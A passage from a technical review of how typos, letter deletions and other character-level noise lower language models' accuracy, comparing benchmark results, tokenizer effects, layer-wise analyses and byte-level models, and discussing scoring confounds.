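| Inference | 33% | 55.8, 49.3, 43.2 | 56.3, 48.8, 40.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 25% | 76.6, 64.9, 61.9 | 74.8, 63.2, 56.2 |
| Exam questions | 25% | 43.4, 37.5, 31.3 | 35.7, 33.2, 30.6 |
| Arithmetic | about 0% | 53.8, 42.7, 38.8 | 46.9, 26.0, 12.0 |

Between the lowest and highest rates of MulTypo edits, the model lost 15.0 points on arithmetic and 12.6 on inference. But guessing gets a third of the inference questions right and almost none of the arithmetic problems. The model lost 56% of its lead over guessing on inference and only 28% on arithmetic. With random edits, it lost 68% of that lead on inference and 74% on arithmetic. So arithmetic is clearly the most fragile task only if the edits are random or the chance level is ignored.

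The choice of typos matters far more for arithmetic than for inference. At the 70% rate, arithmetic accuracy was 38.8% with MulTypo and 12.0% with random edits, while inference accuracy differed by only 2.5 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that realistic typos do less harm because similar ones appear in the training data. They also tested typos collected from Wikipedia's edit history and write that MulTypo's effect generally lies between those of the other two methods. In their table, however, MulTypo usually had the mildest effect of the three, with the highest score in 12 of 15 comparisons.

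MulTypo never alters numbers, so the damage must come from typos in other words, such as "each" or "away" in the problem about pens, or from the way the model writes its solution. Solutions were limited to 200 tokens, so a model that commented on the typos might have reached the limit before giving its answer.

### How damage grows with the edit rate

In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) edited 10%, 30% and 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions and left the answer options intact. They tested 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or earlier. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each, the models' average accuracy was 59.4% on the unedited questions. The following accuracy drops are averages over the 12 models on MMLU, calculated from their reported scores.

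| Edit | 10% of words | 30% of words | 50% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard slip | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Missing letter | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Doubled letter | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The damage grew slightly more slowly than the edit rate and never jumped suddenly. This is closer to what the argument implies for answers that depend on individual words. A doubled letter did only about half as much damage as a missing one, probably because all the original letters are still there.

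These drops are small compared with those of the GPT models that Tao and colleagues tested. Those models lost an average of 22 points on reviews, or about 52% of their margin over random guessing, after random deletions in at most about one word in five. The models in LANTERN lost 5.4 points, or about 16% of their margin, with a letter missing from half of the words. They may have benefited from the intact answer options, but most were much weaker than GPT-4o and had to handle far more damaged words.

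It is harder to draw conclusions from the other benchmarks in LANTERN. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, Kodavali and Singh found no clear trend and suggest that the complexity of the questions outweighs the effect of the typos. A simpler explanation is that most of the models scored between 24% and 34% on the clean questions, where guessing would get 25%, so typos could not lower their scores much.

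Kodavali and Singh also call Gemma-2-2B robust because its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 7.35% on the clean questions to 22.17% with keyboard slips in 10% of the words. Typos are unlikely to triple a model's accuracy. The clean score is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so something probably went wrong in the clean test, such as the program misreading the answers. The instruction-tuned version has the same problem, with its score rising from 9.38% to 28.90%.

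### Short commands and long reports

If repeated cues protect a text, very short texts should be vulnerable. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models on 500 requests to a voice assistant. The requests averaged 6.8 words, and the model had to choose among 60 labels, such as "alarm query". Of the 41 models, 28 were accurate enough on the unaltered requests (above 30%) for a useful comparison. Random typos did more damage than the other changes tested.

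For those 28 models, Ganesh and colleagues report typo drops of 1.3 to 25.9 percentage points. These figures cannot be percentage points if both accuracies come from the same 500 requests, because each request is worth 0.2 points and every drop would be a multiple of 0.2. None of the four typo drops that the paper gives for named models is a multiple of 0.2, but all four match relative drops exactly. The third column below converts them on the assumption that they are relative drops.

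| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported drop | Probable drop in points | Probable accuracy with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 | 4.4 | 59.8% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 8.4 | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 13.4 | 38.4% |

Clean accuracy does not predict robustness, whether or not the reported drops are relative. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy of all the models but lost far more accuracy than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for text with many typos, but that advice may change if the drops are relative. In that case, Qwen2-7B-Instruct would still have been slightly more accurate after the edits because its clean accuracy was so much higher.

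The experiment used a single random set of typos, and the paper does not give the edit rate. A drop of 0.8 points is a net loss of only four requests, so another set of typos could easily change it. Converting the requests to lower case had exactly zero effect on all 28 models, which suggests that the requests were already in lower case. If so, the conversion did not test robustness.

The test's 20-token limit on output, rather than misreading, might have caused DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's large drop. The model is trained to reason before answering, and a smaller version scored zero even on clean requests because its reasoning used up all 20 tokens. If typos made the 7-billion-parameter version reason for longer, some of its errors could be unfinished answers, which the program counted as wrong.

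In *Large Language Model Sensitivity to Data Perturbations in Radiology Report Classification*, Sorin, Collins and Korfiatis tested two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 2,200 long reports on chest scans. The models had to identify the half that described a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The team removed up to 120 random characters from each report.

In this 2025 test, with 120 characters missing, one Gemini version's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 93.7% and the other's from 98.4% to 97.5%. The test was similar in design to Tao and colleagues' experiment, but the GPT models there lost 17 to 26 percentage points.

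Sorin and colleagues do not give the length of the reports, so the edit rate is unknown. In a text as long as an average IMDB review, about 1,330 characters, 120 deletions would remove 9% of the characters, more than the 5% in Tao and colleagues' settings. In a much longer report, they would remove a smaller share. Radiologists may also state the main finding more than once. If they do, the small drops fit the argument about repeated cues.

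Longer texts do not always protect a model from typing errors. MUSR, another benchmark in LANTERN, asks questions about stories that require several steps of reasoning. When Kodavali and Singh put keyboard slips in half of the words, the score of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 50.1% to 40.3%, a larger drop than on the much shorter MMLU questions. Length may not help if a story mentions each clue only once.

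### One model, three kinds of evidence

Comparing results across studies doesn't isolate the effect of the task, because the models and typos also differ. Delaunay (2026) avoids this problem in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* by making the same kinds of edit in three tasks with the same model. The paper covers small decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, so a badly worded reply cannot count as an error.

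Delaunay altered 5%, 10% or 20% of the content words with three or more letters, but never negations such as "not". The first task, e-SNLI, is ordinary inference. The second, HANS, contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, such as "The judge advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the judge". In the third, the model must rate the urgency of a case from a short emergency-room note.

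The table gives the accuracy drop in points for Tev1-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, on 150 texts per task. The brackets show the share of answers that changed, including changes from one wrong answer to another.

| Task | 5% of content words | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 2.0 (2%) | 6.7 (9%) | 12.0 (17%) |
| HANS | 0.0 (0%) | 2.0 (13%) | 16.0 (28%) |
| Emergency triage | −0.7 (1%) | 0.0 (4%) | 1.3 (3%) |

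At the highest rate, typos changed 28% of the answers on HANS but only 3% on triage. Delaunay attributes this difference to the triage notes containing several clues to the same answer. A separate experiment with a larger model supports this explanation. For a note describing "sudden facial droop and slurred speech", the model gave a 98.7% probability that the patient needed immediate care, and deleting any single word changed that probability by less than one percentage point.

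This is the most direct evidence for the argument about repeated cues, but it has two weaknesses. Delaunay assembled the triage notes from prepared clues and neutral filler, so real notes might contain less repetition. Tev1-0.8B was also right on only 62% of the clean notes. A model whose answers depend little on the clues will give the same answer when typos hide them, so a low flip rate doesn't always mean that the model understood the notes.

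On HANS at the 10% rate, 13% of the answers changed but accuracy fell by only 2 points, because many of the changes corrected errors. Nothing changed at the 5% rate, probably because the sentences are so short that 5% of their words rounds to zero.

The effect of typing errors on sentiment classification should fall between their effects on HANS and on triage, closer to triage for long reviews and closer to HANS for SST-2 sentences. Tao and colleagues found nearly equal drops on IMDB and SST-2, which does not fit this pattern.

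### Size, tuning and reasoning

Larger models are usually more accurate on edited text, but mainly because they are more accurate to begin with. The evidence that they also lose less is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' test, a 10% edit rate caused these average relative drops in the instruction-tuned models:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
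| OLMo (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

With typos in 20% of content words across the three tasks, larger models were more robust in two model families but not in the third. Delaunay writes that robustness improves steadily with scale, citing a fall in changed answers from 16.0% for Tev1-0.8B to 6.0% for Nimble-9B, but the full results are less regular.

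| Model | Parameters | Accuracy drop | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.4 billion | 4.9 | 7.8% |
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 9.8 | 16.0% |
| d1 | 3 billion | 11.3 | 13.6% |
| Tev1-4B | 4 billion | 3.3 | 8.0% |
| Clef-Flash | 9 billion | 7.8 | 10.4% |
| Nimble | 9 billion | 3.8 | 6.0% |

The smallest model changed fewer answers than one of the two largest. The two Tev1 models are the fairest comparison because they come from the same series, and the larger one changed half as many answers as the smaller one. Differences between series can be as large as the effect of size.

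Kodavali and Singh find no clear link between size and robustness, but this finding depends partly on how robustness is measured. With keyboard slips in half of the words, the smallest model in LANTERN, with 1 billion parameters, lost 5.5 points on MMLU, and the largest, Phi-4, lost 6.8. As a share of accuracy above chance, the smallest model lost 26% and Phi-4 only 13%. Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, lost 22%, so size does not fully explain robustness even on this measure.

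Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, has no consistent effect either. Zhao and colleagues found that it raised accuracy but often left the drop caused by typing errors as large as before or larger. LANTERN includes four models with and without instruction tuning. On MMLU, with keyboard slips in half the words, the tuned versions of Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lost more accuracy than the untuned ones, while those of Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B lost less.

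Compressing a model seems to do little harm to its accuracy on text with typos. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) stored the parameters of Llama 3 8B in 4 bits each and asked it trivia questions containing typos and other changes. Its accuracy stayed close to that of the uncompressed model.

Step-by-step reasoning raises accuracy on misspelt questions, but it does not reduce the accuracy lost to misspelling. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tests five kinds of edit to the individual letters that make up Korean syllables, and describes reasoning as the strongest remedy. With the most harmful edit, reasoning raised the accuracy of a model with 7.8 billion parameters from 30.6% to 36.8%. It also raised accuracy on unedited questions from 37.7% to 45.4%,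 so the drop caused by the edit grew from 7.1 to 8.6 points. The model lost about 19% of its original accuracy both with and without reasoning.

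## What happens inside a model when letters change

When a word loses a letter, the tokenizer can split it into entirely different tokens. Whether the model misclassifies the review depends on how well it can recover the word from those tokens. Experiments that change the tokens and the letters separately show which change lowers accuracy more.

### How one letter changes the tokens

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (summarised in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025). It starts from single bytes (an ordinary English letter takes up one byte) and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, until its list of tokens reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare strings stay in pieces. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned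 them.

Real lists contain tens of thousands of merges or more, but five invented ones are enough to show the effect.

| Merge | "stupid" | "stpid" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | s t u p i d | s t p i d |
| s + t | st u p i d | st p i d |
| i + d | st u p id | st p id |
| u + p | st up id | no change |
| st + up | stup id | no change |
| stup + id | stupid | no change |

The intact word becomes one token. The misspelt word lacks only the "u" but becomes three tokens, because the last three merges all depended on that letter.

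The model then looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. It learned the vector for "stupid" from the mostly negative contexts in which the word appears. The pieces "st", "p" and "id" occur in thousands of unrelated words, such as "street" and "avoid", so their vectors carry little information about sentiment.

A missing letter can also turn one common word into another. "Boring" without its "o" is "bring", which the tokenizer would probably keep whole. The model then receives a familiar token with the wrong meaning, and only the context ("a bring film") indicates an error.

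*TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that those with more whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos. Tokenizers that use smaller pieces even for correctly spelt words split the clean and misspelt versions of a text more similarly. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared 110 clean prompts with misspelt versions and found that the typos increased the total number of tokens by an average of only 8%.

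### Damaged characters and deleted words

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how strongly such changes affect 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. (Yefan Tao is not the Tao who led the GPT deletion test.) They used 1,000 sentences from five sources, including SST-2. Their main measure is the shift in the model's predictions for the next word, or more exactly the next token:

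1. Give the model a clean sentence and record the probability of every possible next token.
2. Damage the sentence at a rate *ε*, by replacing that share of its characters at random or by deleting that share of its words, and record the probabilities again.
3. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence, *JS*, between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and log 2, about 0.69, if they have nothing in common.
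4. Average over the sentences and repeat for rates up to 50%.

They then fitted a decay curve to each model's results:

1 − *JS*(*ε*) = *A*e<sup>−*kε*</sup> + (1 − *A*)

The left side is the agreement between predictions on clean and damaged text, which starts at 1. *A* is the amount of agreement that damage can remove, and *k* is how quickly damage removes it. The fitted values of *A* range from 0.53 to 0.75. At 0.75, the curve would eventually fall to 0.25, but agreement cannot go below about 0.31, so the curve describes the tested range better than it describes the limit.

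A model may expect a different next word because of the typo in "The story is stpid and" but still label the review negative, so the shift in next-word predictions does not measure sentiment accuracy. With 10% of characters replaced, the shift ranged from 0.24 for Llama-2-7B to 0.36 for two of the largest models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. But larger models usually answer more questions correctly than smaller ones when the text contains typos, so a large shift need not mean many wrong answers.

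The study's best-known number concerns token-edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into another. Changing the token "stupid" to "st", "p", "id" takes one replacement and two insertions, a distance of 3. The table gives this distance divided by the number of tokens in the clean text.

| Tokenizer | 10% of words deleted | 10% of characters replaced | Ratio |
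|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| Llama | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| MiniLM and BGE | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |

At higher rates the ratio falls to about 4. Character noise therefore disturbs the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as word deletion at the same rate, which is the range the paper gives. Much of this ratio arises because character noise damages more words. Replacing 10% of characters hits more than a third of the words in ordinary English, while deleting 10% of words hits one word in ten. The difference per edit is smaller, since a single character edit changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and a single word deletion changes 1.0 to 1.7. The paper at one point attributes the full factor to "a single character substitution", which is inconsistent with these figures.

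Counting changed tokens also exaggerates the harm done by character edits. When Tao, Friedland and Kong compared edits with the same token-edit distance, deleting words changed the model's internal representation of a text about three times as much as editing characters did. The likely reason is that a misspelt word keeps most of its letters.

### Unusual tokens and missing letters

If the odd tokens were the main problem, a model should also struggle with correctly spelled text that has been split into odd tokens. Zhuo and colleagues (October 2025; ICML 2026) tested this on school arithmetic problems. In one experiment they fed the models correctly spelled text letter by letter. In another they split each word at a random point and tokenized the halves separately, so that "apple" might become "app", "l" and "e".

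They also changed the letters within words, either by shuffling them all or by adding typos. To add typos, they made a deletion, a replacement, a swap and an insertion in turn in each chosen word, so the typos were severe. For example, "world" became "w0adl". They changed only words of three or more letters.

| Text given to the model | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
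| Clean, normal tokens | 94.1% | 93.6% | 94.4% |
| Clean, words split at random | 93.5% | 93.2% | not reported |
| Clean, letter by letter | 91.4% | 88.3% | not reported |
| 30% of words shuffled | 71.6% | 79.8% | 91.9% |
| All words shuffled | 40.7% | 35.8% | 90.4% |
| Typos in 30% of words | 48.2% | 62.5% | 74.8% |
| Typos in all words | 1.1% | 6.9% | 16.0% |

Qwen3-30B's score fell by only 2.7 points when it read clean text letter by letter, although almost every token was different. It fell by 45.9 points when 30% of the words had typos. DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 90.4% of the problems when the letters in every eligible word were shuffled, although most people could barely read the text. It solved only 16.0% when every eligible word had typos.

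Shuffling keeps every letter of a word, while the typos delete one letter, overwrite another and add a false one. Losing letters therefore seems to lower accuracy more than receiving unusual tokens does. Consistent with this, when Zhuo and colleagues applied each type of edit alone, deletion lowered accuracy the most and insertion, which leaves all the original letters in place, lowered it the least. No single type lowered accuracy by more than 40%, even with every eligible word damaged, so the figures for four successive edits are a poor guide to the effect of one missing letter.

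*Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports a similar result for clean Chinese text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 77.8% to 74.2% on exam questions and from 78.8% to 76.8% on arithmetic when it received the text one character at a time.

Small models lose more accuracy when text is given letter by letter. The arithmetic score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.8% to 69.6%, and that of Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Perhaps small models learn less about how words are spelled, since common words normally reach them only as whole tokens.

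Extra characters can also greatly reduce accuracy, even when no letter is missing. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 43.4%. Inserting the letter "A" instead reduced it to 3.2%, which was lower than when they inserted two "A"s. They found that the tokenizer often merged a single "A" with a neighbouring letter into one token. When they forced the tokenizer to keep all characters separate, one "A" was no longer worse than two. Unusual tokens are thus fairly harmless if they contain the right letters, but it is hard for the model to recover the original word when a token mixes right and wrong letters.

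### How the models recover words

A model may first write out a corrected text and then answer. Qwen3-30B did this in about 97% of its replies when 30% of the words had typos, and about two thirds of all its replies contained an accurate correction. But telling it not to rewrite the problem lowered its accuracy only from 48.2% to 47.6%. With 30% of words shuffled, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.8%.

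Most of the recovery must therefore happen before the model writes anything. Sentiment tests usually allow only a one-word answer, so the model cannot write out a corrected version of the review first. This limit probably has little effect on performance when the review has only a few typos.

Explanations of the recovery are mostly conjecture. For shuffled words, Zhuo and colleagues point to rotary position encoding, which marks a token's place in the text by rotating its vectors through an angle that depends on its position. Neighbouring letters get similar angles, so the model might still treat the letters of a shuffled word as one group. They did not test this explanation, which would require comparing models that differ only in their position encoding. All the models they tested use rotary encoding, yet accuracy with every word shuffled ranged from 0.8% to 90.4%, so rotary encoding alone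 cannot explain the recovery.

They examined a model reading text with invisible characters. Some of its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the current one, concentrated on the visible letters. But the internal vectors for the clean and altered text drifted further apart as the text went on, so the model did not fully filter out the invisible characters. Neither observation involves shuffled letters or typos.

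### From the first layer to the last

A language model processes its tokens in a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. Researchers can compare the vectors for clean and misspelt versions of a text to see whether the difference grows or shrinks from one layer to the next.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 300 Wikipedia passages, using four versions of GPT-2 (2019) and two small Qwen2.5 models. They first measured how much the damage changed the text the model wrote next, on a scale from 0 (identical continuations) to 1 (nothing in common). The table gives the results for the smallest GPT-2.

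| Damage at a rate of 5% | Change in the continuation |
|---|---|
| Random character replacements | 0.54 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 |
| Random word replacements | 0.21 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 |

When 5% of characters had typos, about half of the continuation changed. The problem with equal rates applies here too, since changing 5% of characters damages about one word in five. The continuation can also change completely without any change in how the model interprets the text, because a negative review can continue in many ways.

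In GPT-2, the two kinds of character-level change left the layers less similar to their clean state than the other changes did. Chan and colleagues warn that this may be partly an artefact. A misspelt word takes up more tokens and shifts all later words, so the fiftieth tokens of the two versions may belong to different words. Comparing the versions position by position then shows a difference even if the model handles both equally well.

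Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, got round this by averaging the vectors of all tokens in a text before comparing them. Their measure for layer *L* is

*D*(*L*) = 1 − cos( *h*<sub>clean</sub>(*L*), *h*<sub>damaged</sub>(*L*) )

where each *h* is the average vector and the cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction. They gave five models arithmetic problems with six kinds of damage, including typos in 5% of characters, and found two patterns. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the difference was large in the early layers, but between a fifth and three fifths of it had disappeared by the last one. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew with depth, except that the models partly recovered from homophones such as "their" for "there".

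The size of the change inside a model is a poor guide to how many answers it will get wrong. In a further test, inserted letters, swapped letters and keyboard slips changed the state of Llama-3-8B's last layer about four times as much as Phi-3.5's. Yet Llama-3-8B still solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved without typos, while Phi-3.5 solved only 60% to 72%.

Changed letters seem to do most of their harm in a model's early layers. Labiosa and colleagues took problems that a model got wrong only because of the changes, and replaced its vectors at one layer with those from the clean text. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, this restored the right answer most often when the layer was among roughly the first eight. Models may assemble words from their pieces in these layers, which would explain the result, but the experiment does not show this directly. It also used only 50 problems for one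 model and 100 for the other.

Most of a typo's effect also stays close to the typo. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), the vector of a token about ten tokens after the typo changed less than 15% as much as the vector at the typo. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and two newer models behaved similarly. A keyboard slip ten tokens before the end of a prompt turned the final vector by 4.7 degrees, while the final vectors of two different prompts were 34.6 degrees apart.

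In a 230-word review, nearly every typo is more than ten tokens away from the point where the model answers, so a typical typo should change the vector there only slightly. But an angle measures how much a vector changes, not which information was lost. A small change could still alter the answer if the typo hid the only opinion word in a short sentence.

### Models that read bytes or characters

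A model that reads single characters or bytes avoids the abrupt input changes that a tokenizer can cause, because deleting a letter leaves the other symbols unchanged. If re-tokenization causes much of the harm, such models should lose less accuracy on perturbed text than models with tokenizers.

Models that read bytes generally handle altered letters better than models that use a tokenizer. An early example is *ByT5* (2021), a byte-reading counterpart of Google's multilingual model mT5. When capitals and small letters were mixed at random, mT5 lost 25.7 points on one test and 14.3 on another, while ByT5 lost 1.5 and 0.2. ByT5 also lost less with every other kind of noise in the experiment. Random capitals are an extreme case, though, because they can cause a tokenizer to break up nearly every word, even though no letters are removed.

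Later studies made the comparison fairer by training both kinds of model on the same data. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) describes a model that groups bytes into patches of varying length. On damaged versions of HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage, it scored 8 points higher on average than a model with a tokenizer. It also did better than Llama 3.1, which had far more training data.

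Neitemeier and colleagues built a model in which a small network turns the characters of each word into one vector, and a larger network then processes the words. It did about as well on clean questions as tokenizer-based models with up to 7 billion parameters. It lost less accuracy than they did when the researchers shuffled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word. Given "The quick brwon", it continued with "fox jumps over the lazy dog", while a tokenizer-based model produced "-out of the 1980s".

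*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) also reports that Llama 3.2's accuracy fell sharply on damaged HellaSwag passages and that two byte-reading models did better. On text in capitals, the better of the two scored 39.7%, compared with 29.6% for Llama 3.2, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

A model that scores close to chance can also look robust, because its score has little room to fall. Khadangi (2026), in *Going Deeper With Memories*, tested five byte-reading models with about 100 million parameters on HellaSwag. Deleting characters changed their scores by only −1.1 to +0.2 points, but they had scored just 29% to 30% on the clean passages.

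Reading characters removes only part of the problem. Tao, Friedland and Kong gave one character-reading model, CANINE, and three models with tokenizers the same extra training in judging how similar two sentences are. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE lost 30% of its clean score and the others lost an average of 47%. If the tokenizer were the only relevant difference, it would account for about a third of the loss in the models with tokenizers, and the missing letters would account for the rest. This split is rough because the four models also differed in their original training, but it agrees with the arithmetic results, where losing letters mattered more than odd tokens.

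This advantage applies to random edits but not to searched ones, as Pruthi and colleagues found.

### What to expect from a few missing letters

The test most similar to the GPT deletion test is in an appendix to the study by Tao, Friedland and Kong. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on clean text and measured the models' accuracy on SST-2 with random character replacements. The drops in brackets are in percentage points.

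| Characters replaced | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% |
| 5% | 88% (3) | 85% (5) |
| 10% | 83% (8) | 79% (11) |
| 15% | 77% (14) | 81% (9) |
| 20% | 71% (20) | 71% (19) |
| 30% | 55% (36) | 57% (33) |

With 5% of characters replaced, the Qwen models lost 3 and 5 points. The four GPT models lost 19 to 25 points on the same kind of sentence, in a test with a 5% chance of perturbation. The two tests are comparable if that chance applied to each character. The Qwen models lost 20 points only when about 20% of characters were replaced, which damages roughly six words in ten.

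These drops are also smaller than the 10 points expected if a model had to guess whenever a six-letter opinion word lost a letter. The Qwen models must still have recognized many of the damaged opinion words, as the arithmetic experiments would suggest for words that keep most of their letters.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Replacing a letter is not quite the same as deleting it, although both remove the original letter. Tao, Friedland and Kong do not say how many SST-2 sentences they used, and they fine-tuned their models, while the GPT models received only an instruction. The rise from 79% to 81% in the last column suggests that chance can move a result by a few points. But even with only 100 sentences, a true drop of 20 points would be very unlikely to appear as a drop of 3.

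It is therefore reasonable to predict that accuracy on SST-2 will drop by 3 to 5 points when each sentence is missing about four letters. If the damage shrinks in proportion, removing one letter per sentence, about 1% of the characters, should lower accuracy by a point or less. At the same edit rate, accuracy should drop less on long reviews than on single sentences, because the effect of each typo fades within a few words and other phrases usually express the same opinion.

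A 20-point drop does not fit this prediction. Even at the higher of the two possible edit rates, missing letters in the reviews would explain only about a seventh to a quarter of the average drop on SST-2. They would explain all of it only if GPT-4o were about as sensitive to damage in 5% of characters as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was to damage in 20%.

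## What a fall in accuracy measures

A scoring program marks an answer as correct only if it matches the stored label. The accuracy drop therefore includes all new mismatches, even those unrelated to a misread word. The Qwen results suggest that missing letters explain only a few of the 19.4 points that GPT-4o lost on SST-2. The table gives four possible causes of the remaining loss and a control for each.

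| Cause | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the review | It doesn't recognise "stpid" and answers "positive" | Compare reviews with a damaged opinion word to reviews with damage elsewhere |
| The edit changes or erases the sentiment | "Full of charm" becomes "full of harm" | Have people label the edited reviews |
| The model's answer is not one of the labels | It replies "neutral" or comments on the spelling | Count unreadable answers separately |
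| The model drifts towards one label | It calls most damaged reviews negative | Tabulate the answers for each stored label |

These problems need different remedies. A clearer instruction may stop a model from commenting on typos, and shifting the threshold can correct drift, but neither helps a model that can't recognise "stpid" as "stupid". All four controls apply only when the perturbations leave the instruction intact.

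Misreading is hard to observe directly, but a researcher can look for signs of it if the program records which letters it deletes. The researcher can then compare reviews in which an opinion word lost a letter with those in which only words like "the" and "film" did. Misreading should cause most of its errors in the first group. If accuracy falls equally in both, the cause is probably something else.

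### Edits that change the right answer

Many readers would guess that "a bring film" should say "boring", but "full of harm" is correct English and gives no hint that the reviewer wrote "charm". Cutting "not" to "no" usually leaves the negation clear, as in "no funny", but cutting "no" to "o" can remove it. If a model answers "positive" to "There is o wit here", the program will count an error even though the answer is defensible.

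Human labels can show how often this happens. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used them to build AdvGLUE, the collection of altered texts that supplied the extra GPT-4 test in *PromptRobust*. They ran TextBugger and other searches on SST-2 and four other tasks, then had five people label each text that passed automatic filters. They kept a text only if at least four of the five gave it the original label.

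According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the edits found by search changed the meaning or misled people. That overstates the evidence from human judgments, because 90% is roughly the share of texts removed by the whole selection process. Automatic filters first discarded 60% to 80% of the texts, either because at least one model still classified them correctly or because too many words had changed. Of the remainder, 30% to 40% failed because people disagreed about the label, and 20% to 30% because people agreed on a different one. People rejected about 50% to 70% of the texts they saw, or roughly 10% to 30% of all the texts.

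Typos confused people less than replaced words did. On SST-2, agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.74 for intact sentences, 0.50 for TextBugger's texts, and 0.20 to 0.24 for three attacks that replace words. So even TextBugger's typos made the sentiment noticeably harder to judge. Random typos should do less harm.

People also disagree with some of the stored labels when nothing is misspelt. On 100 intact SST-2 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that individual annotators matched the label 89.2% of the time and a majority vote 95.0% of the time. A useful control therefore needs human labels for both the intact and the edited version of each sentence. Different people should label the two versions, working from scratch as FLUKE's annotators did in the second stage of checking. Suppose the majority vote matches the label for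 95% of the intact sentences and 92% of the edited ones, while a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. Changed or erased sentiment could then plausibly account for about 3 points of the model's 20-point drop.

This control is limited because models can sometimes read text that people can't, such as the shuffled words that Zhuo and colleagues tested. An edited review that people fail to classify may still contain the information needed to identify its sentiment.

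### Answers outside the two labels

A model that should answer with one word may still reply "mixed" or point out a typo, so the scoring program needs a rule for such replies. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024) describes the rule used in Amazon's open-source testing library. The library searches the reply for any valid label, so "The answer is 3." counts as 3. If it finds none, it records "unknown", which typically counts as wrong. It does not recognize rephrased labels, such as "negative" when the valid labels are 0 and 1.

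For classification, the library measures robustness to typos as the change in this score. A model that phrases its answers differently when the input has typos will therefore look less robust, even if it classifies every review correctly. A search for label words could also count a wrong answer as correct, by finding "positive" in "This is not a positive review."

Unreadable answers lower accuracy more than guesses do, because some guesses are right by luck. They should therefore be counted separately for the clean and the edited reviews. Suppose 790 of 1,000 answers are right, 60 are wrong and 150 are unreadable. Accuracy is 79% over all the reviews but 93% over the readable answers. If the model had been forced to choose one of the two labels, it would have scored between 79% and 94%, depending on how many of the 150 it got right. Reporting only the 93% would also mislead, since a model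 probably gives unreadable answers mostly to reviews it is more likely to get wrong.

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, counted invalid replies in a test of four models on misspelt passages. The models had to reply with 0, 1 or 2, and only 35 replies (under 0.04%) didn't fit. Formatting errors therefore can't explain the changes they found. Another solution is to ignore the written reply and compare the probabilities the model gives to the permitted labels, as the Charmer attack did with Llama 2. This always yields a permitted label, but it no longer tests the reply an ordinary user would receive.

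### Drift towards one label

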